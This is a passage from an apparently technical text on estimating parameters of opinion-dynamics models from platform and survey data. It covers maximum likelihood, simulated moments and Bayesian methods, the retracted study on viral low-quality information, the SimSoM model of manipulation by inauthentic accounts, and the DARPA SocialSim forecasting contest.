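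The method of simulated moments needs no such formula. The modeller condenses the record into K summary statistics m₁ to m_K, runs the model at a trial value of ε, computes the same statistics from the run, and looks for the ε that minimises the average squared difference:

(1/K) Σ [mₖ(record) − mₖ(run at ε)]².

If the only statistic is the number of changed minds, its value in the record is 2. Runs average 1.35 at ε = 0.20, 2.0 at 0.27 and 2.8 at 0.35, so this method also gives an estimate of 0.27. It needs many runs, because a single run of four exchanges gives a whole number between 0 and 4.

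The modeller can infer much less about ε from the final opinions alone. Suppose the four exchanges involved four separate pairs, and μ, the fraction of the gap that each person moves, was 0.5. Two pairs then end in full agreement, and the other two are still 0.30 and 0.40 apart. The modeller can no longer set a lower limit on ε, because the pairs in agreement may have started 0.25 apart or only 0.01 apart. If the modeller also does not know who met whom, there is no upper limit either, because the two pairs still apart may never have talked. If μ is unknown too, a pair that ends 0.15 apart may have ignored each other, or may have started 0.25 apart with μ = 0.2, or 0.30 apart with μ = 0.25.

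### Errors and running times

Lenti and colleagues simulated 100 agents and generated 120 artificial records for each setting. They tested three levels of modeller knowledge. In the easiest, the modeller sees every opinion and every exchange. In the next, failed exchanges are hidden, much as a platform shows reposts but not the posts that people read and ignored. In the hardest, the modeller sees all exchanges but has only yes-or-no signals of opinion, such as a hashtag. The errors below are medians for short records of 16 steps with four exchanges each. The last column covers records of all lengths.

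| What the modeller sees | Error in ε, likelihood | Error in ε, simulated moments | Time ratio, moments to likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| All opinions and exchanges | 0.019 | 0.079 | 207 |
| All opinions, successful exchanges only | 0.020 | 0.080 | 11.8 |
| All exchanges, eight opinion signals per step | 0.035 | 0.131 | 2.2 |

Across all settings, maximum likelihood had a median error of 0.013 and a median running time of 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.040 and 7.5 seconds for simulated moments. Maximum likelihood loses most of its speed advantage in the hardest case because it must recalculate the whole history of opinions for each new guess about the starting opinions.

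Simulation is probably less weak than the accuracy gap suggests. Lenti and colleagues used 18 summary statistics, all derived from the number of successful exchanges per step, including measures of skew and correlations between successive steps. More data sometimes increased the error. In the fully observed case with 128 steps, going from one exchange per step to four doubled it from 0.022 to 0.044. Borile and colleagues prove that at the maximum of the likelihood, the probabilities κⱼ add up to the number of successful exchanges. When the distances are known, a modeller who matched only the average number of successes would therefore get the maximum-likelihood estimate, given enough runs. The other 17 statistics may mostly have added noise. Lenti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to find the best statistics. Simulation also works for models whose likelihood nobody can write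 down, an advantage these tests could not show.

When a platform's records omit failed exchanges, treating reposts as a list of all encounters makes every encounter appear to succeed, and the estimate of ε is far too high. Lenti and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all the pairs that could have met, but they assume that the number of failed exchanges is known and that agents meet at random. If a feed mostly showed people posts they already agree with, few exchanges would fail, and the assumption of random meetings would lead to a high estimate of ε.

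In all these tests, the model itself had generated the data, and both methods were given the correct rule and the correct value of every parameter except ε and, in the hardest case, the starting opinions. Success under these conditions shows that the estimator works, but it is no evidence that people have a confidence bound. If people simply copied celebrities, either method would still return the value of ε that fit best, however poor the fit. Moor-Smith and Carpentras, whose models failed on survey data, had earlier also tested them on artificial opinions with random noise added. For three of the four models, the fitting procedure still worked with small amounts of noise. With more noise, the fitted parameters removed influence from the models, as they did for the survey.

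### Bayesian estimates and parameters that fit equally well

A Bayesian estimate is a probability distribution over parameter values. The modeller chooses a prior, the distribution before seeing the record, and multiplies it by the likelihood:

p(ε | record) ∝ L(ε) · p(ε).

If all values of ε from 0 to 0.5 are equally probable at first, the chance that ε lies between 0.25 and 0.30 is 10%. The four exchanges raise that chance to 24%. This probability describes what is known about ε more fairly than the single number 0.27.

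When the likelihood is not available, modellers can use approximate Bayesian computation. They draw parameter values from the prior, run the model with each, and keep the values that produce summary statistics close to those of the record. In *Variational Inference of Parameters in Opinion Dynamics Models*, Lenti, Silvestri and De Francisci Morales (2024) compared this method with two that use the likelihood. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples more probable parameter values more often, and variational inference approximates the posterior distribution with a simpler one. Their model divides agents into leaders and followers, and each role has its own confidence bound and backfire threshold, the distance beyond which agents' opinions move further apart. They ran 912 experiments on artificial data.

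| Method | Error in the bounds and thresholds | Agents given the wrong role |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Bayesian computation | 0.125 | 47% |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.051 | 22% |
| Variational inference, normal distribution | 0.044 | 9% |
| Variational inference, more flexible distribution | 0.036 | 6% |

The roles were harder to recover than these figures suggest. Leaders made up between 1% and 20% of the agents. If the experiments covered those settings evenly, a modeller who called everyone a follower would have been wrong about 7% of the time, so only the last method did better, and only slightly. Its error fell to 1.8% in experiments where the two roles behaved differently, leaders had enough successful exchanges and opinions had not converged. Once a population reaches consensus, nearly every exchange succeeds whatever ε is, so the record contains little information about ε.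 The simulation-based method had to estimate up to 404 unknowns from only 1,000 runs.

Some parameters are hard to estimate even with ideal data. Borile and colleagues gave the estimator the starting opinions, every encounter and its outcome. Their estimates of ε were off by only about 0.001, even with ten agents, but their estimates of μ were 10–15% too high, and more data did not remove the bias. An exchange provides information about μ only if the pair had previously influenced each other or someone else, which is more common when μ is high. When both parameters were unknown, many combinations of ε and μ fitted almost equally well for some true values.

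Modellers can look for such valleys in advance by generating artificial records of the same size as the real one and checking whether they can recover the parameters they used. If they find a valley, they should report all of it and base their conclusions on every parameter combination in it. Measuring two people's opinions just before and just after a conversation can also help, because researchers can then calculate μ directly from how far each person's opinion moved.

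### Records from Reddit and Twitter

Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020), in *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces*, fitted a bounded-confidence model with backfire to Reddit discussions from 2008 to 2017. They chose 375 users who had written at least ten comments a month in r/politics for at least half of that period. The record contains about 90,000 replies between these users and 144,000 posts in r/politics and similar communities. It does not contain the users' opinions or show whether a reply drew two users together or drove them apart. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each reply was to be attractive or repulsive, given the current guess about opinions, and adjusting the opinions and the positions of the communities to make the record more probable.

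Monti and colleagues compared four preset combinations of the confidence bound and the backfire threshold instead of estimating ε freely. Combinations with little backfire fitted best, and the one with frequent backfire fitted worst by far. They conclude that the backfire effect is negligible among active participants in Reddit's political conversation.

They checked the fit using votes on posts, which the algorithm had not seen. As expected, users got higher scores in communities closer to their own estimated opinion, but the correlation between distance and score was only −0.127, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Pairs of users in conflict, judged by the votes on their comments, were also further apart than other pairs, by a median of 0.06 on a scale of length 2. Both effects are statistically clear but very small.

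The estimated positions of some communities are odd. Monti and colleagues fixed r/The_Donald, a community of Donald Trump's supporters, at 1.00. The algorithm placed r/Republican at 1.00 and r/progressive at 0.99, but put r/Conservative at the opposite end, at −1.00. The scale does not match the usual political spectrum, so a confidence bound on it is hard to interpret.

The conclusion about backfire also depends on the assumption that users influence each other very slowly. For the Reddit data, Monti and colleagues fixed the effect of an attractive reply at 0.1% of the gap between two users' opinions and the effect of a repulsive one at 0.01%. The average user replied to others in the sample about 240 times. Even if all those replies were attractive and moved the user towards the same opinion, they would close only about a fifth of the gap. If all were repulsive, the gap would widen by about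 2%. The fit therefore depends mainly on who replies to whom, and much less on changes in opinion. The sample may also understate backfire, because users repelled by the discussion could have stopped commenting.

A more recent study works with far more people. Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta (2026), in *D-MODD*, used 57 million tweets about climate change from 2022 and followed about 692,000 users. They placed each user on a scale according to whom the user retweeted, with the centre of the pro-climate camp at +2 and that of the denialist camp at −2. They repeated this every week, using the previous three weeks of retweets, and measured how positions x changed between weeks. Their model is

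dx = F(x) dt + √(2D(x)) dW,

where F(x) is the average direction of movement, D(x) is the strength of random changes and dW is random noise. Users tended to move back towards the centre of their own camp, and the random changes were largest between the camps.

The model closely reproduces the weekly changes, but Achitouv and colleagues had derived F and D from those same changes. In a more demanding check, they found that the one-week changes predict the two-week changes well. Measurement error could also explain part of the pattern. If a user with a constant opinion of 2 happens to retweet unusual accounts and gets a position of 3, the next measurement will probably be closer to 2. That looks like a pull towards the camp even though the user's opinion has not changed. A typical user's position had a standard deviation of about 1.1 over the year, more than a quarter of the distance between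 the camps, which seems a lot for opinions on climate change. Achitouv and colleagues report similar dynamics with other time windows, but that does not rule out measurement error. The model also has no term for influence between users, so it cannot provide an estimate of ε.

### Hidden opinions and distorted distances

Achitouv and colleagues compared the positions they assigned to users with a language model's judgement of those users' own tweets, and the two agreed for 96% of 576 users. The comparison covered only users near +2 or −2 whose tweets consistently took one side. It supports the division into camps but does not test the distances between users, including moderate users, on which a confidence bound depends.

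Posts are also an incomplete sample of public opinion. *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics* (2026) combines Twitter sentiment with people's response to the epidemic itself, and calculates how much weight the tweets need for the model to reproduce the observed epidemic. The average weight was about 17%. This estimate depends on the model, but it is a reason not to treat tweets as the opinion of a population.

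The best approach is to treat posts as noisy signals of a hidden opinion and estimate that opinion together with the model's parameters. In the hardest case that Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales tested, maximum likelihood recovered the starting opinions with a median R² of 0.90 for records of at least 64 steps. But the agents who posted in that test were chosen at random, and their probability of posting "yes" equalled their opinion. On a real platform, people with strong views may post more often, and a modeller would need outside data, such as a survey of the same users, to correct for this.

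Surveys also have a measurement problem. An answer scale ranks people, but the step from "neutral" to "agree" may differ in size from the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". The choice of numbers matters too. Starnini and colleagues note that on scales from 1 to 10, many respondents seem to treat 5 as the midpoint, although the scale has no middle number.

Carpentras and Quayle (2023), in *The psychometric house-of-mirrors*, made two scales from a survey of more than 140,000 people about their trust in science. Each scale averaged the answers to three questions, and one question appeared in both. A score of 10 on one scale corresponded to about 7 on the other. They then used each scale to set the starting opinions in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. For some countries, the predicted averages differed between the two scales by up to 26% of the scale, and some countries had a positive view of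 science on one scale and a negative view on the other. Because this model never changes the average opinion, the difference was already in the survey scores.

A distorted opinion scale can leave no value of ε that fits the data. Suppose two people with opinions of 0.70 and 0.95 influence each other, while two others at 0.10 and 0.40 do not. The distances are 0.25 and 0.30, so an ε of 0.27 fits. If the questionnaire instead records the square of each opinion, everyone stays in the same order, but the first pair is now 0.41 apart and the second only 0.15. No ε can then fit both pairs under the rule that people influence each other only when their opinions are closer than ε. Carpentras and Quayle show the same effect in a whole population. They generated data with the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, distorted the scale, and found that the same model with the correct parameters no longer reproduced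 the data. A distorted scale could therefore partly explain why the bounded-confidence models failed in the survey test by Moor-Smith and Carpentras.

Carpentras and Quayle suggest estimating the spacing between answers along with the other parameters. This is probably the best available remedy, but on an 11-point scale with fixed ends it adds nine unknowns, and a wrong model may then also fit the data. Using the same questions in an experiment that measures influence and in the survey that supplies the starting opinions would avoid some of this problem.

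### Influence or prior similarity

Suppose 80% of linked pairs on a platform hold the same view of a claim. They may have persuaded each other, linked because they already agreed (homophily), or read the same news. All three produce the same snapshot. Fitting a bounded-confidence model to that snapshot attributes the agreement to influence, because the model has no other mechanism that produces agreement.

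Retweets make the problem worse because, in the data that Achitouv and colleagues used, a retweet is both a contact between two users and evidence of their opinions. If a user starts to retweet a new group, the estimated opinion moves towards that group by construction, even if the user changed sides years earlier.

The timing of links helps separate influence from prior similarity. If linked pairs agree 80% of the time but already did so before they linked, influence has not increased their agreement. A modeller can also compare each pair with people who had similar opinions and a similar history but did not link. Even then, something unrecorded, such as a new job, could have changed both a person's contacts and opinions. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the platform decides at random who sees a post. Prior similarity is then the same on average among people who see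 the post and people who don't, so a later difference in opinion is due to the exposure. Such experiments usually cover one kind of post over a few weeks, so a modeller can use them to set the strength of influence and estimate the remaining parameters from the larger record.

### Checking the fit on held-out data

Modellers can check a fit by holding back part of the record and predicting it. In the four-exchange example, leaving out the exchange at 0.25 gives an estimate of ε = 0.19. The fitted model then predicts only a 28% chance that this exchange changed minds, although it did. With so few data, this failure shows only that the estimate is imprecise, but a similar one in a record of thousands of exchanges would count against the model.

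How hard a test is depends on which data the modeller holds back. If a modeller removes random exchanges from a long record, the same users' other exchanges from that week remain, and they reveal most of what the model has to predict. Overlapping time windows cause a similar leak. In the data of Achitouv and colleagues, each weekly position uses three weeks of retweets, so neighbouring positions share two of those weeks. Holding back the whole final period is a harder test. De, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and Forecasting Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, judged a model of Twitter users by its forecasts, which were more accurate than those of the alternatives they tried. A model that forecasts one record well may still forecast another poorly. *Advancing Opinion Dynamics Modeling with Neural Diffusion-Convection-Reaction Equation* (2026) tests the classical DeGroot model,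 in which people adopt a weighted average of their contacts' opinions, and reports a typical forecasting error of 0.15 for an election in Delhi and 0.80 for one in the United States.

Later data also show whether the platform has changed. Monti and colleagues kept each community's position fixed for ten years and anchored their scale on r/The_Donald, which opened only in 2015. New ranking algorithms or moderation rules can change who meets whom, and modellers who keep parameters fixed may mistake that for a change in how people influence each other. Modellers can estimate parameters over shorter periods, as *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics* does with three-day intervals, and mark known changes to the platform. Shorter periods contain fewer exchanges, so each estimate is less precise.

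For ε, the most useful comparison on held-out data is between the full model and the same model with influence switched off. If the full model predicts no better, the record does not support the estimated bound, however narrow its margin of error. The full model should also be compared with one in which people only choose like-minded contacts, because that model can also predict who will agree with whom.

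## A retracted model of how low-quality information goes viral

A mistake in comparing a model with data can make a failed test look like a success, even when researchers set the model's parameters from platform data and test it on a separate record. In *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017) asked why false news spreads as widely as true news if most people prefer the truth. They answered that people receive too many posts and look at too few of them. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in June 2017, and dozens of news outlets covered it, but the authors retracted it in January 2019.

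### The limited-attention model

The agents pass on memes, meaning anything that can spread from person to person, such as a link, a picture or a hashtag. Each meme has a quality f between 0 and 1, drawn at random, which can represent truthfulness or originality. Each agent has a feed with the α most recent messages from its neighbours. At each step the computer picks one agent at random. With probability μ, that agent posts a new meme. Otherwise it reshares a message m from its feed, with probability

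P(m) = f(m) / Σ f(j), summed over all messages j in the feed.

The message then appears at the top of the neighbours' feeds and pushes out the oldest one. The parameter α represents attention, and μ represents information load, because a higher μ fills the feeds with more competing memes.

If a feed holds three messages with qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the agent reshares them with probabilities of 60%, 33% and 7%. Agents therefore always favour the better of two individual messages. But if a feed holds one message of quality 0.9 and three copies of a meme of quality 0.3, the three copies together have a 50% chance of being reshared, the same as the better message. A good meme can also drop out of a short feed before the agent has a turn.

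Qiu and colleagues measured the outcome with Kendall's rank correlation τ between a meme's quality and the number of times agents shared it. At τ = 1 the better meme always gets more shares, and at τ = 0 quality makes no difference. If there were no ties, τ = 0.17 would mean that the better meme gets more shares in 58.5% of pairs. They ran each setting 20 times, with 100,000 memes per run. On scale-free networks of 1,000 agents with an average of 20 links each, τ fell as information load rose and as attention shrank. The result held on larger, sparser and more clustered networks.

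### Data from three platforms

To set μ, Qiu and colleagues took a million Twitter users from a 2014 sample and calculated what share of each user's tweets and retweets were original tweets. The average was about 0.75. For α, they used about ten million scrolling sessions from 2016 on the mobile app of Tumblr, a blogging platform. They counted how often a user scrolled at least 500 pixels and then stopped for at least a second, which happened about 14 times per session on average.

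With both parameters at their averages, τ was about 70% of the highest value the model could reach. When each agent instead got values drawn from the recorded distributions, τ fell to 0.17. Very short feeds lower τ a lot and very long ones raise it only a little, so τ is lower in a mixed population than in a uniform one with the same average.

The calibration has weaknesses unrelated to the retraction. An original tweet can contain an old link or hashtag, so 0.75 is probably too high for the rate of new memes. The two distributions come from different platforms, so they can't show whether people who post a lot also read less. When every agent had the same μ, the model reproduced the recorded popularity of Twitter hashtags only for μ below 0.2. At high μ no meme went viral, so any viral memes in the calibrated model presumably depend on the minority of users who mostly reshare.

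The test data came from Emergent, a project whose reporters tracked and checked rumours. Qiu and colleagues compared Facebook shares of 742 articles that supported true claims or debunked false ones with shares of 383 articles that supported false claims or disputed true ones. Both groups were equally likely to go viral. The reporters chose claims that were already circulating on social media, so the sample provides little evidence about falsehoods that nobody shared. Qiu and colleagues then split the simulated memes in the same two-to-one ratio, at a quality of 0.34, and these two groups also appeared to be about equally popular. In the journal version, they concluded that low-quality information "is just as likely to go viral". A news report by Akpan (2017), *Study retracted*, presented the Facebook data as support for the model's prediction. The report has since gained an editor's note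 and a new headline.

### What was wrong

According to the retraction notice, the analysis had two errors. The minor one was a software bug that gave τ = 0.15 for the calibrated model instead of 0.17. The serious one was that the model's curves in the comparison with Facebook came from erroneous data. With the correct data, high-quality memes have a much broader distribution of popularity and low-quality memes do not become popular, so the model does not predict that the two are equally likely to go viral. According to the notice, all other results still hold, including the finding that overload and short attention weaken the link between quality and popularity.

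τ can be as low as 0.17 even though low-quality memes almost never go viral, probably because τ covers all memes and most are never reshared. If three out of four messages carry a new meme, agents share each meme 1.33 times on average, including the original post, so at least two-thirds of memes are never reshared. τ therefore mostly reflects whether a meme gets a first or second reshare, which is largely luck, and contains little information about the rare memes that reach many people. A weak correlation would have been poor evidence for equal virality even if the curves had been correct.

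The errors arose when the researchers processed the simulation's output. In Sargent's terms, this failure of verification hid a failure of validation. The model's rules, the calibration data and the Facebook record were unaffected. An error in the model, such as letting agents choose from the whole network's posts instead of their own feeds, would have put every simulated result in doubt. An error in the calibration data, such as a faulty count of Tumblr sessions, would have left the results for each value of α intact but undermined the claim about where real platforms lie. Mislabelled Emergent articles would have made only the test unreliable.

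The failed claim was one of sufficiency, the kind that agent-based models are best suited to establish. Filippo Menczer, a co-author, told Lee in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* that limited attention is an important ingredient but does not seem sufficient by itself, at least in this model. Limited attention could still contribute to the spread of false news among real people, and the retraction is not evidence against that.

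### Finding errors with open code and data

Qiu and colleagues had made their code and data public, but a member of their own team found the errors, in the spring of 2018. Gelman (2019), in *Widely cited study of fake news retracted by researchers*, quotes a *Rolling Stone* report that the team was trying to reproduce its own results at the time. The team told the journal right away, but deciding between a correction and a retraction took almost a year.

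Open code helps only if someone runs it. Running a script that regenerates every graph from the raw output would probably have exposed the erroneous curves. The rules fit in a few dozen lines of code, so an outsider could also have rewritten the model from its description and compared the two groups of memes again. Neither check would show whether a one-second stop on Tumblr is a good measure of attention.

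Researchers also have to be willing to report the errors they find, and they have a reason to keep quiet about a bug if readers take a retraction as a sign of fraud. Gelman describes a case at another journal, where one member of the editorial board opposed retracting a badly flawed paper because he saw no deliberate misconduct. Gelman showed the board that the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics list honest error as a ground for retraction, but it still did not want to retract the paper.

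### From limited attention to inauthentic accounts

Menczer and Alessandro Flammini, a co-author of the retracted paper, then tested whether manipulation could make low-quality memes as popular as high-quality ones, which limited attention alone had not done. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) added accounts that pose as ordinary users and spread only zero-quality content. The model produced equal popularity only when these accounts were present, and a few were enough. With more of them, or with more deceptive content, low-quality memes became more popular than high-quality ones.

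Lou and colleagues point out that the model can reproduce both kinds of finding from real platforms: studies in which true and false news spread equally, and one in which false news spread further. But matching both is weak evidence for the model, because changing two free parameters is enough to produce either result. The model restores the claim of sufficiency, now for manipulation. It shows that manipulation can be enough to make low-quality information go viral, but not whether this happened on real platforms.

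*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents SimSoM, a model that developed from the same preprint. SimSoM has three parameters for manipulation. Infiltration, γ, is the probability that an authentic account follows any given inauthentic one. Deception, φ, is the probability that an inauthentic post has the maximum appeal. Flooding, θ, multiplies the apparent engagement with inauthentic posts.

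| Element | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic accounts | 10,006, with about 180 followers each | Twitter data from June 2017 |
| Share of posts that are new, μ | 0.5 | average for English-language tweets |
| Feed length | 15 messages | platform data |
| Quality of authentic posts | 0.90 on average | distribution estimated from data |
| Appeal of authentic posts | 0.17 on average | chosen so that few posts go viral, as on real platforms |
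| Inauthentic accounts | 5% of the number of authentic ones | rough estimate for Twitter |
| Infiltration γ | 0.0001 to 0.1 | sweep |
| Deception φ | 0 to 1 | sweep |
| Flooding θ | 1 to 64 | sweep |

The network is a large improvement on an artificial one, but it does not represent Twitter as a whole. Truong and colleagues kept users who had shared at least ten links to news sources, including at least one to a low-quality source, and then selected a densely connected core. They had no data on how inauthentic accounts connect, so they built that part of the network with a growth rule similar to the one Vazquez analysed. μ also changed from 0.75 to 0.5, possibly because an average over tweets gives more weight to heavy retweeters than an average over users. They report that their results are robust to different values of μ and of the feed length.

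An agent in SimSoM reshares a message with a probability proportional to its appeal, engagement and recency. Quality is not in the formula, and among authentic posts it is independent of appeal, so a poor post by an authentic account has the same prospects as a good one, even without manipulation. The retracted paper was an attempt to explain how falsehood could do as well as truth among people who reward quality. SimSoM doesn't assume that people reward quality, so this puzzle doesn't arise. Under the assumed distribution, fewer than 1% of authentic accounts' posts have a quality below 0.5, so nearly all the low-quality content comes from inauthentic accounts by construction. SimSoM can therefore show how far such content spreads, but not what share of real misinformation inauthentic accounts cause.

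### How large the effects are

Truong and colleagues measured the average quality of the messages in authentic users' feeds, relative to a network without inauthentic accounts. They ran the simulation ten times for each setting.

| Manipulation | Relative quality |
|---|---|
| Infiltration at 0.1 | below 50% |
| Maximum flooding, infiltration at 0.01 | below 70% |
| Maximum deception, infiltration at 0.01 | about 70% |
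| Infiltration at 0.1 with maximum flooding or deception | 40% |
| Infiltration at 0.1 with both | 30% |

They conclude that infiltration is the most harmful tactic and that inauthentic accounts can do great damage by getting only a small fraction of a community to follow them. This description understates how extreme the model's highest setting, γ = 0.1, is. The model has about 500 inauthentic accounts, so at that setting each authentic user follows about 50 of them alongside 180 authentic ones. Inauthentic accounts therefore make up more than a fifth of the accounts a user follows, compared with under 3% at γ = 0.01. At γ = 0.1, each inauthentic account also has about 1,000 authentic followers, over five times the average for an authentic account.

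The ranking of tactics also depends on the range tested for each one. Infiltration varied by a factor of 1,000 but stayed at 0.01 in the tests of flooding and deception alone. If real inauthentic accounts rarely exceed that level, higher infiltration is not the relevant comparison, and flooding and deception could matter more. A platform could narrow the realistic range of infiltration by measuring how many users follow the accounts it removes.

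Targeting groups did less damage overall than spreading followers at random, even when the targets were influential accounts. Targeted users were worse off, but the rest of the network was largely spared, so the average outcome was better than under random targeting. Someone concerned about one vulnerable community would draw a different conclusion from the same runs. The differences were significant only at high infiltration. In the 2019 version, which used artificial networks, targeting popular accounts was slightly more harmful than random targeting when infiltration was low.

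Truong and colleagues tested the role of the network's structure by shuffling its links in ways that preserved its hubs, its clusters or neither. Hubs made the network significantly more vulnerable, but clusters made no significant difference. This may be because these runs assumed that members of every cluster were equally likely to follow inauthentic accounts.

The evidence that SimSoM resembles a real platform is still mostly qualitative. Its results agree with the finding that false claims can spread further than true ones on Twitter, but Truong and colleagues did not test whether the model could forecast held-out data. A platform could use its own logs to check the model's prediction that, as a post spreads, the number of people who see it grows more slowly than the number of reshares, roughly as reshares to the power of 0.8 for posts by inauthentic accounts and 0.56 for posts by authentic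 ones.

In SimSoM, posts reach people only through the accounts they follow. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that platforms increasingly recommend posts from accounts that users don't follow, which could change how much each tactic matters. They also note that generative AI lets manipulators produce appealing content at scale. In the model, this would increase deception and flooding, but it would increase infiltration only if AI also helped manipulators win followers.

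## The DARPA SocialSim contest: forecasting activity on GitHub, Reddit and Twitter

Truong and colleagues did not test SimSoM's forecasts, but forecasting was the main test in SocialSim, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's *Computational Simulation of Online Social Behavior* (2017) invited proposals in February 2017, and the projects ran until 2021. According to DARPA's *SocialSim*, the government had until then relied on small teams of experts to speculate about how information might spread online, and the accuracy of their speculation was unknown. The agency wanted simulations that could help analyse disinformation campaigns and get information to people during disasters.

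Several university teams took part. Virginia Tech (2017) announced more than $6.7 million for the team it led, and *DARPA SocialSim*, from the University of Central Florida (UCF), lists a $6.2 million grant to the university. The University of Southern California (USC) worked with Indiana University and the University of Notre Dame. The company Leidos supplied the data, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory designed the measures.

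### The tasks

The first task concerned GitHub, a site where programmers store code in shared folders called repositories. Each team received about 30 months of activity records and had to forecast who would do what, to which repository and when, over the next month. *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2019) describes the USC team's entry. Its authors include Menczer and Flammini, who also co-wrote the retracted paper on limited attention. The test month was February 2018. The team built its agents using only the records from August 2017 and the second half of January 2018, which covered about 2 million users and 3.3 million repositories.

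A later task added Reddit and Twitter. The teams had to forecast how web links, names of malware and ID numbers of security flaws would spread within and between the three platforms. Murić, Tregubov and colleagues report in *Large-scale agent-based simulations of online social networks* (2022) that the training data covered 32 months of GitHub and Reddit and 19 months of Twitter, up to August 2017. On the day of the contest, the organisers released two more weeks of data from a later, unannounced period. The teams then simulated the following six weeks, with about 200,000 users and 500,000 tweets and posts.

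The contest is a stricter test than holding back part of one's own data, but only for what a team submitted at the time. Blythe and colleagues kept improving their models after the GitHub contest.

### Agents built from individual histories

The USC team represented each GitHub user with a separate agent. Suppose that in ten days a user uploads code eight times to repository X and reports two problems, which GitHub calls issues, in repository Y. The agent then acts once a day on average. In the model that Blythe and colleagues call the baseline, the agent draws the type of action and the repository separately, each according to the user's past frequencies. It uploads code to X with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and reports an issue in Y with a probability of 4%. In the remaining 32% of cases, it does something the user has never done, either uploading code to Y or reporting an issue in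 X. The ground-event model avoids such combinations by drawing the action and the repository as a pair, so the agent uploads code to X with a probability of 80% and reports an issue in Y with a probability of 20%.

The team tested four other models:

- The preferential attachment model changes how agents choose a repository to watch (bookmark) or fork (copy in order to develop it separately). The agent picks another user who has worked on one of the same repositories, and then a repository that this user has worked on. In both choices it favours popular candidates.
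- The link prediction model estimates from the whole network how likely each user is to act on each repository, including ones that are new to the user.
- The Bayesian model draws a user, a kind of action and a repository in turn, with probabilities measured from the data. An action loses half its weight every 30 days.
- The null model copies the last two weeks of records and changes the dates.

The baseline and ground-event agents never respond to one another, and their rates and probabilities stay constant throughout the simulation.

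The simulator processes a queue of events in time order. If one agent is due at 9:00 and the next at 9:40, the program jumps from the first to the second without simulating the minutes between. The agent at the front of the queue chooses an action, the program records it, and the agent rejoins the queue at a later time that depends on its usual rate of activity. With this method, about 3 million agents took 30 million actions on 6 million repositories in around 20 minutes on a single computer. The team needed the full population because samples of tens or hundreds of thousands of agents gave inconsistent and often misleading results.

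For Reddit and Twitter, Murić and colleagues replaced some of the fixed probabilities with learned decisions. When an agent's turn comes, the program determines which posts the agent can see. On Twitter, these are mostly less than two days old. A statistical model then estimates the probability that the agent will respond to each post, and the agent acts on a post with a high estimated probability. The Reddit version uses about 200 features, such as how similar a post is to topics the user has written about.

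Platform records omit the posts that people saw and ignored, so Murić and colleagues trained the Reddit model with posts that the user had not commented on, many of which the user had probably never seen. They report 92% accuracy for the Twitter model, but this figure is hard to interpret without the share of retweets among the test cases. If only 8% of the cases were retweets, a model that always predicted "no retweet" would also be 92% accurate.

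Constant rates also fail to reproduce bursts, the surges of activity that often follow outside events. The team therefore added a second queue of triggers. Each trigger activates many agents within half an hour. The program copies each trigger's size and participants from bursts in the training data.

### How to score a simulation

By the contest of December 2018, the organisers had 57 measures of accuracy, as Garibay, Oghaz and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Agent*, report. At the level of users, one measure compares the real and simulated lists of the 500 most popular users. It uses rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

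RBO = (1 − r) Σ r^(d−1) A(d),

where A(d) is the share of the first d places that the two lists have in common, and r, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weight falls. At the level of communities, an example is the percentage of members who contribute code. At the level of the whole platform, the measures include the number of bursts and the distribution of links among users.

Many of the measures compare two distributions. Here is an invented example for the number of times that posts are reshared.

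| Reshares | Real | Simulated | Real, running total | Simulated, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | 15% | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 to 9 | 10% | 14% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 or more | 5% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the running totals, here 0.10. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the real distribution P and the simulated one Q with their average M:

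JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example it is 0.025. Both numbers suggest a close match, but the simulation has only a fifth as many posts with ten or more reshares as the real data, and those posts matter most in a study of viral falsehoods. Neither measure shows whether the right posts went viral.

A common measure for counts over time is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and actual counts. It can rate a forecast that puts a spike at slightly the wrong time below one that predicts no spike at all. Suppose a topic gets 10, 10, 100, 10 and 10 posts in five successive hours. A flat forecast of 10 has an RMSE of 40, while a forecast with the correct peak one hour late has an RMSE of 57, because it is wrong in two hours instead of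 one. *Modeling information diffusion in social media*, another SocialSim team's account of its four years in the programme, describes a similar real case, in which a nearly flat forecast of Venezuelan political tweets had a slightly lower error than a model that had captured the spike.

### Results for GitHub

*The DARPA SocialSim Challenge* (Blythe, Ferrara and colleagues, 2019) gives exact scores for two measures: the error in the forecast number of people who contribute to a repository each day, and R², the share of the variation in issue reports between repositories that the forecast accounts for.

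| Model | Daily contributors, RMSE (lower is better) | Issue reports, R² (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Null (replay of two weeks) | 10.08 | 0.03 |
| Link prediction | 10.11 | 0.58 |
| Bayesian | 12.26 | 0.05 |
| Ground-event | 13.90 | 0.75 |
| Preferential attachment | 15.41 | 0.74 |
| Baseline | 16.11 | 0.74 |

Replay was the best model on contributors and the worst on issue reports. It may have done well on contributors because it preserves the difference between weekdays and weekends, which constant rates remove, but that would not explain why link prediction did almost as well. Replay's very low score on issue reports might be due to a handful of unusual projects in late January, since a few repositories with huge numbers of reports can dominate R².

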